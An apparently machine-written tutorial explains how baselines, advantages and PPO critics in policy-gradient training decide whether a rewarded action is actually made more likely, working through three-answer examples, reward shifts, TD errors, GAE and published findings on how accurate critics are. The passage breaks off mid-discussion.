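# Rewarded versus reinforced: how baselines and advantages separate reward from reinforcement in policy-gradient training

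## How a policy-gradient update uses reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader or an environment scores the action with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to earn more reward in future. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities with which the system picks its actions. They include REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as central to training language models.

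An action with a positive reward often doesn't become more likely after a policy-gradient update, because the update compares the reward with what the system's answers to the same question usually earn. For example, a grader might give an answer 0.5 points out of a possible 1, with no penalty. If the system's answers to that question usually earn more, a training step that is working correctly can make this answer less likely.

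### Policies, logits and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard set-up as an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent chooses actions by following a rule called a policy, and training aims to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In the methods discussed here, the policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, or "state", and the system then draws one action at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Training therefore reveals the rewards of only the sampled actions.

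A neural network does not produce the probabilities straight away. It first produces one adjustable score per action, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write z(a) for the logit of action a and π(a | s) for the probability of a in situation s. Then

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the policy of a language model in this form, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one of them always takes something from the others. And only the differences between logits matter: add 5 to every logit and every probability stays where it was. So a logit is no estimate of how much reward an action will bring. It is a setting that training turns up or down.

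In many tasks one action leads to another and rewards arrive along the way. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards from that action onward, often with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that comes with the action, r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Lambert notes that training language models from human feedback usually uses γ = 1, so later rewards count in full. When there is only one action and one reward, the return equals the reward.

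### The update in one line

For one sampled action, the whole family shares a single formula:

Δθ = η · c · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and Δθ is the change that the training step makes to them. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. The coefficient c is a number computed from the reward. If c is positive, the parameters move in the direction of the gradient; if c is negative, they move the opposite way. Lambert introduces policy gradients with the same product but writes Ψ instead of c.

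The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient as an average that can be estimated by sampling. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over the policy's choices, Σ π(a) R(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) is its reward. Its gradient is Σ R(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, this is the same as Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a), which is again an average over the policy's choices. A program can therefore estimate it by drawing actions from the policy and averaging R(a) ∇log π(a) over them.

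For a small step, the change in log π(a | s) is roughly the gradient multiplied by Δθ, which equals η · c · ‖∇ log π(a | s)‖². The learning rate η is positive and a squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of c decides whether the action's log-probability rises or falls. This holds for a single sampled action. A real training step adds up the updates from many samples, which all change the same parameters, so an answer's probability can fall even when its own c is positive, or rise when its c is negative.

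*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the logit updates for a softmax policy. The logit of the sampled action changes by η · c · (1 − its probability), and the logit of every other action changes by η · c · (0 − its probability). If c is positive, the sampled action's logit rises and the others fall, with the more likely actions' logits falling furthest. If c is negative, all these changes reverse direction. When the sampled action already has a probability near 1, its logit hardly changes, because 1 minus its probability is nearly zero.

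All this assumes that the sampled actions came from the policy being updated, which is called on-policy training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code strictly on-policy, making a single gradient update after generating each group of responses. Other set-ups reuse a batch, and Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the data, and PPO and GRPO include a correction for this mismatch.

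### The coefficient is where the algorithms differ

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, calls c the "gradient coefficient" and uses it to compare seemingly different training methods. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) built their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, on the same idea. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written demonstrations, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's correct answers, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the method never directly lowers the probability of any answer. In the plainest form of REINFORCE, the coefficient is the reward itself. PPO computes the coefficient by rescaling an advantage (explained below) and in some cases setting it to zero.

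The methods also differ in where their data comes from and how they score it, but once the data and rewards are fixed, most of the remaining difference is in c. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) compared several objectives that differ in clipping and normalisation and also found that, at the level of logits, their gradients share a common form multiplied by a scalar that varies by method.

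If c is the raw reward, a positive reward such as 0.5 always gives a positive coefficient, so it cannot push the action's probability down. The coefficient can be negative only if the algorithm subtracts something from the reward, and the number it subtracts is called the baseline. The simplest baseline is an average of recent rewards or of the rewards in the current batch. A more elaborate one is a value estimate, which predicts the return that the current policy can expect from the present situation. PPO trains a separate network, the critic, to make this prediction. The result of the subtraction is called the advantage, and it is positive if the action did better than the baseline and negative if it did worse.

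Designers added baselines to reduce noise, not to punish mediocre answers. Rewards vary widely in a small sample, which makes the updates vary too. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduces this variation, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on which action was sampled. As a side effect, an answer with a positive reward gets a negative push if its reward is below the baseline.

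### Three answers to one question

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a question. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0.5 and C earns 0. The policy currently chooses A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Its mean reward is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | +0.25 |
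| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.75 |

B's reward is positive but below average. If the policy draws B, the bracketed factor in the logit formula is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B, −0.6 for A and −0.1 for C. If the coefficient is the raw reward of 0.5, the logit of B rises by 0.35η, and the logits of A and C fall by 0.30η and 0.05η. If the coefficient is the reward minus the mean, −0.25, the logit of B falls by 0.175η, and the logits of A and C rise by 0.15η and 0.025η. Both updates use the same draw and the same reward, but with a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use, the first raises the probability of B from 0.30 to about 0.44 and the second lowers it from 0.30 to about 0.24.

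The second update slightly raises the logit of C, the worst of the three answers, although the policy did not draw C and the grader did not score it in that step. C's probability still falls, from 0.100 to about 0.098, because A's logit rises by more. A sampled update changes every answer's logit based on a single draw, and the changes to the answers that were not drawn differ only according to their current probabilities.

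Whether B's reward is above or below the mean depends on both the policy and the grader. If the probabilities of A and C were swapped, so that the policy gave the worthless answer 60% of the time and the best one 10% of the time, the mean reward would drop to 0.25. B's reward of 0.5 would then be 0.25 above the mean, and the update would push B's probability up. Training can therefore make an answer more likely early on and less likely later, even though the grader's score for it never changes, because the policy has improved.

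### The same example in a language model

For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The reward is the score a grader gives the pair. The grader may be a trained reward model or, as in *AceReason-Nemotron*, a fixed rule that checks the response against a known answer. A reward of 0.5 might mean that a program passed half its tests.

Lambert writes that many implementations treat the whole response as one action. The three-answer example then carries over almost unchanged, except that the number of possible responses is astronomically large and the policy's mean reward has to be estimated. The alternative is to treat each token as a separate action, taken given the prompt and the tokens so far. The two views are consistent because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a push on the response is a push on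 each of its tokens.

The grader usually scores only the finished response. Wang and colleagues show that when γ is 1, the return from every token equals that final score. Unless the algorithm has a critic that predicts a separate value at each token, the opening words of B get the same coefficient as the mistake that lowered its score by half a point. If A and B begin with the same sentence, a batch containing both will raise that sentence's probability because of A and lower it because of B.

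### Rewarded and reinforced

In the second update, B was rewarded but not reinforced, a distinction that everyday speech often doesn't make. As a first working definition, an action is rewarded when the grader assigns it a reward (here, a positive one), and it is reinforced when the update makes it more likely. The grader determines whether an action is rewarded, but whether it is reinforced also depends on the baseline and, through the baseline, on what else the policy tends to do.

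The technical literature does not separate the words "reward" and "reinforcement" in this way. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that REINFORCE follows the gradient of "expected reinforcement", by which he meant the expected value of the signal that researchers now call reward. The algorithm's name preserves this usage. Lambert, who suspects that the name was chosen before the words it stands for, gives the expansion as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Three decades later, *DeepSeekMath* uses "reinforcement" for making a response more likely and "penalty" for making it less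 likely. In Williams's terms, B received a reinforcement of 0.5, offset by a baseline of 0.75, while in the later terms the same update penalised B.

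## REINFORCE with and without a baseline

A single draw of B, which earns a reward of 0.5, raises B's probability if the algorithm uses the raw reward and lowers it if the algorithm first subtracts a baseline of 0.75. Averaged over everything the policy might draw, however, B's logit falls by the same amount with or without the baseline.

### Reinforcement comparison

The practice of judging a reward against earlier rewards is older than REINFORCE. Williams credits it to Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and calls it "reinforcement comparison". The learner keeps a running estimate of the reward it can expect and updates on the difference between the actual reward and that estimate. One common way to compute the estimate is

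r̂(t) = κ r(t − 1) + (1 − κ) r̂(t − 1),

where r(t − 1) is the previous reward, r̂ is the estimate, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimate follows the rewards. With κ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.75 followed by a reward of 0.5 drops to 0.725. Sutton compared several algorithms on networks with a single unit that had two possible outputs. According to Williams, the one that amounts to REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison beat all the others.

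Williams called b, the number subtracted from the reward, the "reinforcement baseline". His definition allows b to be zero, so the versions with and without a baseline are both REINFORCE. Many people now use "REINFORCE" to mean only the version with b = 0. Here, "plain REINFORCE" means that version.

For a unit with two outputs and rewards of only 0 or 1, plain REINFORCE with a suitable learning rate is the same as an older rule called linear reward-inaction. A reward of 1 makes the chosen output more likely, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Williams compares this with associative reward-penalty, a rule with an extra term that makes the other output more likely after a failure. Subtracting a baseline has a similar effect without the extra term.

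Williams's definition also requires that the baseline not depend on the output just produced. A running average meets this condition if it includes only earlier rewards. The baseline may depend on the input, so a question whose answers usually earn high rewards can have a higher baseline than one whose answers usually earn low rewards.

### Deriving the softmax update

For a softmax policy, the log-probability of an action a is its logit minus a term that all actions share:

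log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(b)).

To find out how a logit z(k) affects this, differentiate with respect to z(k). The first term contributes 1 if k is the action a itself and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(b)), which is the probability π(k). The gradient is therefore

∂ log π(a) / ∂z(k) = 1[k = a] − π(k),

where 1[k = a] stands for 1 when k is a and for 0 when it isn't. Multiplying by the learning rate and the coefficient gives the logit update already described, with c written out as the reward minus the baseline:

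Δz(k) = η (R(a) − b) (1[k = a] − π(k)).

Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, derives this update with b = 0 and then adds the baseline as a variation.

Plain REINFORCE closely parallels supervised learning. Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 21*, from a University of Toronto course, considers a network that classifies handwritten digits. Supervised training changes the logits in proportion to 1[k = correct digit] − π(k). REINFORCE replaces the correct digit with the network's guess and multiplies the result by the reward, in effect treating the guess as if it were the right answer. If a wrong guess earns a positive reward, the update still makes that guess more likely.

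The formula treats each logit as a separate parameter. In a neural network, the logits share parameters, so an update for one question also changes the logits for others. The proof that follows also covers networks, but the arithmetic for the three answers is exact only when each logit is a separate parameter.

### Why the baseline drops out of the average

The sampled update depends on which action the policy happens to draw. The expected update is the average of all the possible sampled updates, each weighted by the probability of its action. Leaving out the learning rate, it is

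Σ π(a) (R(a) − b) ∇log π(a) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) − b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a).

The number b can move outside the second sum because it is the same for every action. Since π(a) ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the second sum is

Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline contributes b times this gradient to the expected update, so the expected update is the same for every b.

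Williams proved this in 1992 for networks in which each weight could have its own baseline. He concluded that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient if all weights share one learning rate. In Van Roy's version of the proof, the baseline can depend on the current parameters and on everything that happened before the current action, so it can be a running average of past rewards.

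The proof fails if b varies with the action. In the extreme case where the baseline is the reward of the action just drawn, every coefficient would be R(a) − R(a) = 0, and the policy would never change.

In tasks with several steps, the same argument justifies ignoring rewards that arrived before an action. Suppose an agent receives 5 for its first action and −1 for its second, which ends the episode. The total is +4, so after this episode an update based on the total makes the second action more likely. An update based on the return from that action onward uses −1 and makes it less likely. Grosse notes that dropping the earlier rewards leaves the gradient estimate correct on average, since an action cannot influence rewards that came before it. The 5 was already fixed when the agent chose its second action, so subtracting it from the total is the same as using a baseline of 5.

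The expected update is the same for every permitted baseline, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one over another. Williams calls this an important limitation of his analysis. He prefers adaptive baselines such as the running average because experiments showed that they can greatly speed up learning.

### A single draw of B and the average draw

Take the three-answer example again (rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), now with a learning rate of 0.4. When the policy draws B, the logits change as follows:

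| Answer | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| B | +0.14 | −0.07 |
| C | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Without a baseline, B's probability goes from 0.30 to about 0.35. With the baseline it goes to about 0.27.

But the policy draws B only 30% of the time, and draws of the other answers change B's logit too. The next table gives the change in B's logit for each possible draw, before multiplying by the learning rate.

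| Answer drawn | Probability | Change in B's logit without a baseline | Change in B's logit with a baseline of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.075 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.35 | −0.175 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | +0.225 |
| Average | | −0.075 | −0.075 |

Without a baseline, every draw of B raises B's logit. The logit still falls overall because the policy draws A twice as often, and each draw of A, which has a reward of 1, lowers B's logit by 0.30. In a batch of 100 draws that exactly matches the policy's probabilities, draws of B add 10.5 to B's logit and draws of A subtract 18. With the baseline, draws of A subtract only 4.5, draws of B subtract 5.25, and draws of C add 2.25. The net change is −7.5 in both cases.

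B becomes rarer over time with or without the baseline. Plain REINFORCE makes B more likely each time B is drawn, but the updates after other draws outweigh these increases. The baseline moves much of the fall into the updates that follow draws of B itself, so a single sample can show it.

Softmax policies have a compact formula for the average. Summing the logit update over all draws gives

expected change in z(a) = η π(a) (R(a) − R̄),

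where R̄ is the policy's mean reward. The baseline b does not appear in it, but the mean does. Even when an algorithm subtracts nothing, the sign of the expected logit change depends on whether the answer's reward is above or below the mean. The comparison with the average comes from the softmax function itself, because raising one answer's probability has to lower others.

When b = R̄, the sampled coefficient has the same sign as the expected logit change. With another baseline, the signs can differ. If b = 0.3, for example, a draw of B has a coefficient of +0.2 and raises B's logit, although the average change in that logit over all draws is still −0.075. The sign of a sampled coefficient therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of baseline.

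Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures advantages against the current policy's expected return, which here is R̄. The average of these advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero. In the example, 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0. If the answers earn different rewards and the policy gives each a nonzero probability, at least one must have a negative advantage, however high the rewards are.

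Williams considered the simpler case of a unit with two outputs whose rewards are both positive. Without a baseline, each draw makes the chosen output more likely, so the policy sometimes moves towards the worse one. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every draw moves the policy towards the better output, because the better output becomes more likely when drawn and the worse one becomes less likely. With three answers, a single draw can still move the policy the wrong way. In the example, drawing C raises B's logit by 0.225, although the average update lowers it.

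### Early reinforcement and later suppression

The expected update for B changes direction as the policy improves. At the early probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean reward is 0.25 and B's advantage is +0.25, so B's logit rises on average by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 before scaling by the learning rate. At the later probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it falls on average by 0.075.

Under plain REINFORCE, a draw of B has the same effect at both stages. B's probability is 0.3 in each case, so each draw adds 0.35 to its logit, for an average gain of 0.105 per step. The difference comes from draws of A, which lower B's logit. Early on, the policy draws A 10% of the time, and the average decrease is 0.03 per step. Later, it draws A 60% of the time, and the average decrease is 0.18. B's gain from its own draws is therefore larger than the decrease from A early on and smaller later.

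It is possible to say exactly when B's logit turns around. The mean reward is π(A) + 0.5 π(B), and since the three probabilities add up to 1,

R̄ − 0.5 = (π(A) − π(C)) / 2.

B is above average while C is more likely than A, and below average once A has overtaken C. The expected update always raises A's logit and lowers C's, so A keeps becoming more likely relative to C, and B switches from above average to below average only once. If training starts from the early probabilities and follows the expected update in very small steps, B's probability rises from 0.30 to a peak of about 0.51, when A and C are each at about 0.25, and then falls.

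For a while, then, training makes B the policy's most likely answer. One could fairly say that training reinforces B in the first half of the run, but it suppresses B in the second half.

At the start, the logits of A and B increase at the same rate, 0.075, because A has three times B's advantage (0.75 against 0.25) but the policy samples A only a third as often.

### When the logit rises and the probability falls

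So far B's logit and its probability have moved together on average, but they need not. The probability of an answer depends on its logit relative to all the others. For a small step,

change in π(a) ≈ π(a) × (change in z(a) − average change in the logits),

where the average weights each logit's change by that answer's probability. An answer's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the policy's other likely answers gain more.

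The original example already contains such a case. When the policy draws C and the baseline is 0.75, B's logit rises, but A's logit rises twice as much, so B's probability falls from 0.300 to about 0.292 at a learning rate of 0.4. In that example, B's probability falls whether the policy draws A, B or C.

The gap between reward and reinforcement can also appear in the expected update. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean reward is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68, so the answer that earns 0.8 has an advantage of +0.12.

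| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Expected logit change | Expected probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.32 | +0.192 | +0.082 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.12 | +0.012 | −0.004 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.68 | −0.204 | −0.078 |

The last two columns leave out the learning rate, and the final column is the small-step approximation. The middle answer is better than average and its logit rises, but its probability falls. With a learning rate of 0.4, one expected update lowers that probability from 0.100 to about 0.098.

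The cause is the factor π(a) in the expected logit change. The policy draws the best answer six times as often as the middle one, so updates raise the best answer's logit far more often. That logit rises by 0.192 and the middle answer's by only 0.012, so the middle answer's probability falls. The worst answer loses a lot of probability, but all of it goes to the best answer, along with a little of the middle answer's.

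Drawing the middle answer still makes it more likely, because its coefficient is positive. But that happens in only one draw out of ten, which isn't enough to make up for the other nine.

A positive advantage therefore makes the sampled action more likely when the update uses a single sample and a small enough step. In the expected update of a softmax policy with free logits, it guarantees only that the action's logit rises, not that its probability does.

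### The natural policy gradient

A variant called the natural policy gradient closes this gap. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than by how far the parameters move, as ordinary gradient ascent does. Grosse describes this as correcting for the geometry of the space of policies. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to each combination of parameters.

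For a softmax policy with free logits, the entry of F for answers a and b is π(a)(1[a = b] − π(b)). Write Adv(a) for the advantage of a. The ordinary expected gradient for a is π(a) Adv(a), so the natural step has to be a set of logit changes that F turns into that gradient. The advantages themselves have this property:

Σ F(a, b) Adv(b) = π(a) (Adv(a) − Σ π(b) Adv(b)) = π(a) Adv(a),

because the weighted average of the advantages is zero. (Strictly, F has no ordinary inverse here, since adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Any solution gives the same policy.) The natural update is therefore simply

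Δz(a) = η Adv(a).

The logit update no longer contains the factor π(a), so an answer's logit doesn't change more slowly just because the answer is rare. The average logit change is also zero, so for a small step each answer's probability changes by about η π(a) Adv(a), which has the same sign as its advantage. In the example, the middle answer's probability rises from 0.100 to about 0.103 at a learning rate of 0.4.

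This holds only for small steps. At a learning rate of 2, the natural update would lower the middle answer's probability to about 0.095, because the best answer's probability grows so fast that it takes probability from an answer only slightly better than average.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the grader adds 10 to all its scores, so that A, B and C earn 11, 10.5 and 10. The mean rises from 0.75 to 10.75, and B's advantage is still −0.25. If the grader instead subtracts 1, the scores become 0, −0.5 and −1, the mean is −0.25, and B's advantage is again −0.25. Adding any constant k to every reward also adds k to the mean, so k cancels out of the advantage.

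Once the algorithm subtracts the mean, the sign of a reward does not by itself affect training. A grader that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from −1 to 0 produce the same training if the gaps between the scores are the same. A negative reward can also produce a positive advantage. Under the second scale and the early policy, the mean is −0.75, so B has a reward of −0.5 and an advantage of +0.25.

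Without a baseline, REINFORCE makes a sampled action more likely whenever its reward is above zero, even if that reward is low for the task. Grosse illustrates this with a task that has right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, drawing a wrong answer changes nothing. If they earn 11 and 10, drawing either makes it more likely, and the right answer gets only a slightly stronger push. If they earn −9 and −10, drawing either makes it less likely. Grosse also summarises REINFORCE as making high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. As a description of single updates, that fits REINFORCE with a well-chosen baseline much better than the plain version.

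Shifting the rewards in the three-answer example to 11, 10.5 and 10 makes the individual updates much larger but leaves the average update unchanged. With the same learning rate of 0.4 and no baseline, one draw of B raises its probability from 0.30 to about 0.98. One draw of C, the worst answer, raises its probability from 0.10 to about 0.96. At the starting probabilities, B's expected logit change is still −0.075 before multiplying by the learning rate.

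The cancellation also has exceptions in algorithms that use a baseline. The first is a baseline that doesn't follow the shift. A fixed baseline of 0.75 would leave B with a coefficient of 9.75 after the grader added 10. A running average catches up, but slowly. With κ = 0.1 and a roughly constant policy, B's coefficient takes about 35 draws to become negative again. Early in that period, the algorithm reinforces whatever the policy draws, including C.

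Another exception occurs when the constant is added at every step and the agent controls how long an episode lasts. For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it leaves a maze by either a 3-step route or a 10-step route. The two routes return −3 and −10. If the robot chooses each half the time, the mean is −6.5, and the short route has an advantage of +3.5. If 2 is added to the reward of every step, the routes return +3 and +10, the mean is +6.5, and the short route's advantage is −3.5. Training now reinforces the long route instead, because the robot receives the constant more times in a longer episode.

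No baseline that satisfies Williams's condition can undo this, because the expected update has changed. For language models, adding a constant once to the score of each finished response is harmless under a mean baseline, but adding it for every token favours longer responses. In a task that never ends and discounts later rewards, adding a constant k at every step is harmless because it raises every return by k / (1 − γ), whatever the agent does.

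## PPO and the learned value estimate

The mean reward was easy to calculate in the three-answer example, but for a language model, PPO (proximal policy optimization) has to rely on the critic's prediction of it. Whether an update makes an answer more or less likely then depends on that prediction, which can be wrong.

### The actor and the critic

Researchers call the policy the actor when they train it alongside a critic. The critic takes the prompt and the tokens so far and outputs one number, V(s), which predicts the return from that point. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), researchers usually build a language model's critic by copying the policy or the reward model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. The paper reports that for a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimizer need 112 GB of memory.

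Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between V(s), its prediction in situation s, and G, the return that followed. The derivative of the average squared error with respect to V(s) is 2(V(s) − E[G | s]), where E[G | s] is the average return from s, so the error is smallest when the prediction equals that average. For the three-answer question, a perfectly trained critic would output 0.75.

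But the average return changes as the policy improves, and the critic's estimate has to catch up. At the early probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean reward was 0.25. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the critic's estimate has risen only to 0.4.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage if V = 0.75 | Advantage if V = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
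| C | 0 | −0.75 | −0.4 |

With a learning rate of 0.4, drawing B lowers its probability from 0.30 to about 0.27 under the accurate critic but raises it to about 0.31 under the lagging critic. The direction changes when the critic's prediction passes 0.5, which takes seven updates if the critic starts at 0.25 and each update closes a tenth of the gap to 0.75.

When the whole answer is one action, the critic's prediction is a permitted baseline, so the lag doesn't change the expected update.

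A critic can also predict too high a reward. If its output has no upper limit, it might predict 1.1 for an easy question, and a fully correct answer with a reward of 1 would get an advantage of −0.1.

### The temporal-difference error

Because the critic makes a prediction before every token, PPO can compare predictions within a response. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, of token t is

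δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The TD error is the reward for the token, plus the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V is zero. Lehmann derives the Bellman equation, in which the true value of a situation equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. With an exact critic, TD errors therefore average to zero over the policy's choices, and a positive one means things went better than usual from that point.

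Suppose a response has three tokens and the grader gives it a reward of 1 at the end. There is no discounting, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 before the first, second and third tokens.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |

The three errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the prediction at the start. The predictions in between cancel.

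Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that if the grader gives only 0 or 1, the true value of an unfinished response is the probability that it will end up correct. If the critic is right, token 2 reduced the chance of success from 80% to 30%. Token 2 might be a wrong step that token 3 happened to repair.

### Generalized advantage estimation

To turn TD errors into advantages, PPO normally uses a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up the TD errors from the current token onward and gives later ones less weight:

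Adv_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own TD error. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the return minus V(s_t). Lambert notes that PPO doesn't require GAE, but he knows of nobody who uses anything else.

In the three-token response, the sign for token 2 depends on λ:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
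|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.225 | +0.457 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.15 | +0.165 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Token 2 has an advantage of −0.5 + 0.7λ, which is negative whenever λ is below about 0.71. The update then makes the token less likely, even though the response received full marks. The update can also make a token in a failed response more likely. If the grader had given 0 and the predictions were the same, token 1 would still have an advantage of +0.3 at λ = 0, and the update would make it more likely. At λ = 0.95, its advantage would be about −0.45.

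At λ = 0, the final reward directly affects only the last token's advantage. The advantages of tokens 1 and 2 depend only on the critic's predictions, so they are the same whether the response succeeds or fails.

If the critic is exact, −0.5 is the true advantage of token 2, and λ = 0 recovers it from a single response. At λ = 1, the estimate depends on how the response ends. After token 2, the response succeeds 30% of the time, for an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and fails 70% of the time, for an advantage of −0.8. The average is still −0.5, but the successful response in the example pushes token 2's probability up. Raising λ therefore makes the estimates noisier but less dependent on the critic. Schulman and colleagues (2015) show that λ below 1 biases the expected update only if the critic is inaccurate, and that λ = 1 adds no such bias however inaccurate the critic is.

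With λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, every token of a response that earns 1 gets a positive advantage as long as the critic's predictions stay below 1. A response that earns partial credit can include tokens with zero or negative advantages. If the three-token response earned 0.5, its advantages at λ = 1 would be 0, −0.3 and +0.2.

PPO regularly lowers the likelihood of tokens. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues separated the updates that raise likelihoods from those that lower them, then measured whether each set moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. In PPO, the lowering updates worked against the raising ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the lowering updates keep the policy exploring.

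### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a PPO critic on competition mathematics with DeepSeekMath 7B. From each intermediate step of a solution, they had the policy finish the problem 256 times and took the success rate as the true value. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the policy nearly always failed, and low values to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65% during training. Among five next steps sampled from the same point, the critic identified the best one at a rate close to chance for most of the run.

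Explained variance, a common check on the critic, would not have revealed this problem. It measures how much of the variation in returns the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, a range that normally indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one within a problem.

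VinePPO drops the critic and by default estimates each value from nine fresh continuations. It is otherwise identical to the PPO set-up it was compared with, and it reached higher test accuracy on both datasets with both models tested. Better value estimates therefore seem to matter, at least for mathematics at this scale.

Wang, Li and colleagues studied changes in the critic's prediction, which are what a TD error measures before the final token. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and compared the critic's predictions with success rates from up to 128 continuations at nine points in each response. In one response, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across all responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first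 checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

This is about as accurate as guessing, though some of the changes were small and the estimates noisy. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, keeping only changes larger than one standard error raised a standard critic's accuracy from 50.5% to just 51.2%. TPPO is named for its redesigned critic, which builds its prediction from one contribution per token and reached 53.9% on the same test. Even so, TPPO improved average in-domain mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model.

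The main runs in that work used λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1. With these settings, a wrong value prediction changes the size of a token's advantage but not its sign, as long as the prediction stays between 0 and 1. At lower values of λ, the same errors can reverse the sign.

Errors in the critic's value estimates can also bias the advantages of a whole stretch of tokens, as Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). Their PPO runs on long mathematical reasoning got worse soon after the start, and the responses became much shorter, although nothing in the rule-based grader appeared to favour short ones. They had initialised the critic from a reward model, as is common. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response neared completion,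 and each rise produced a positive TD error.

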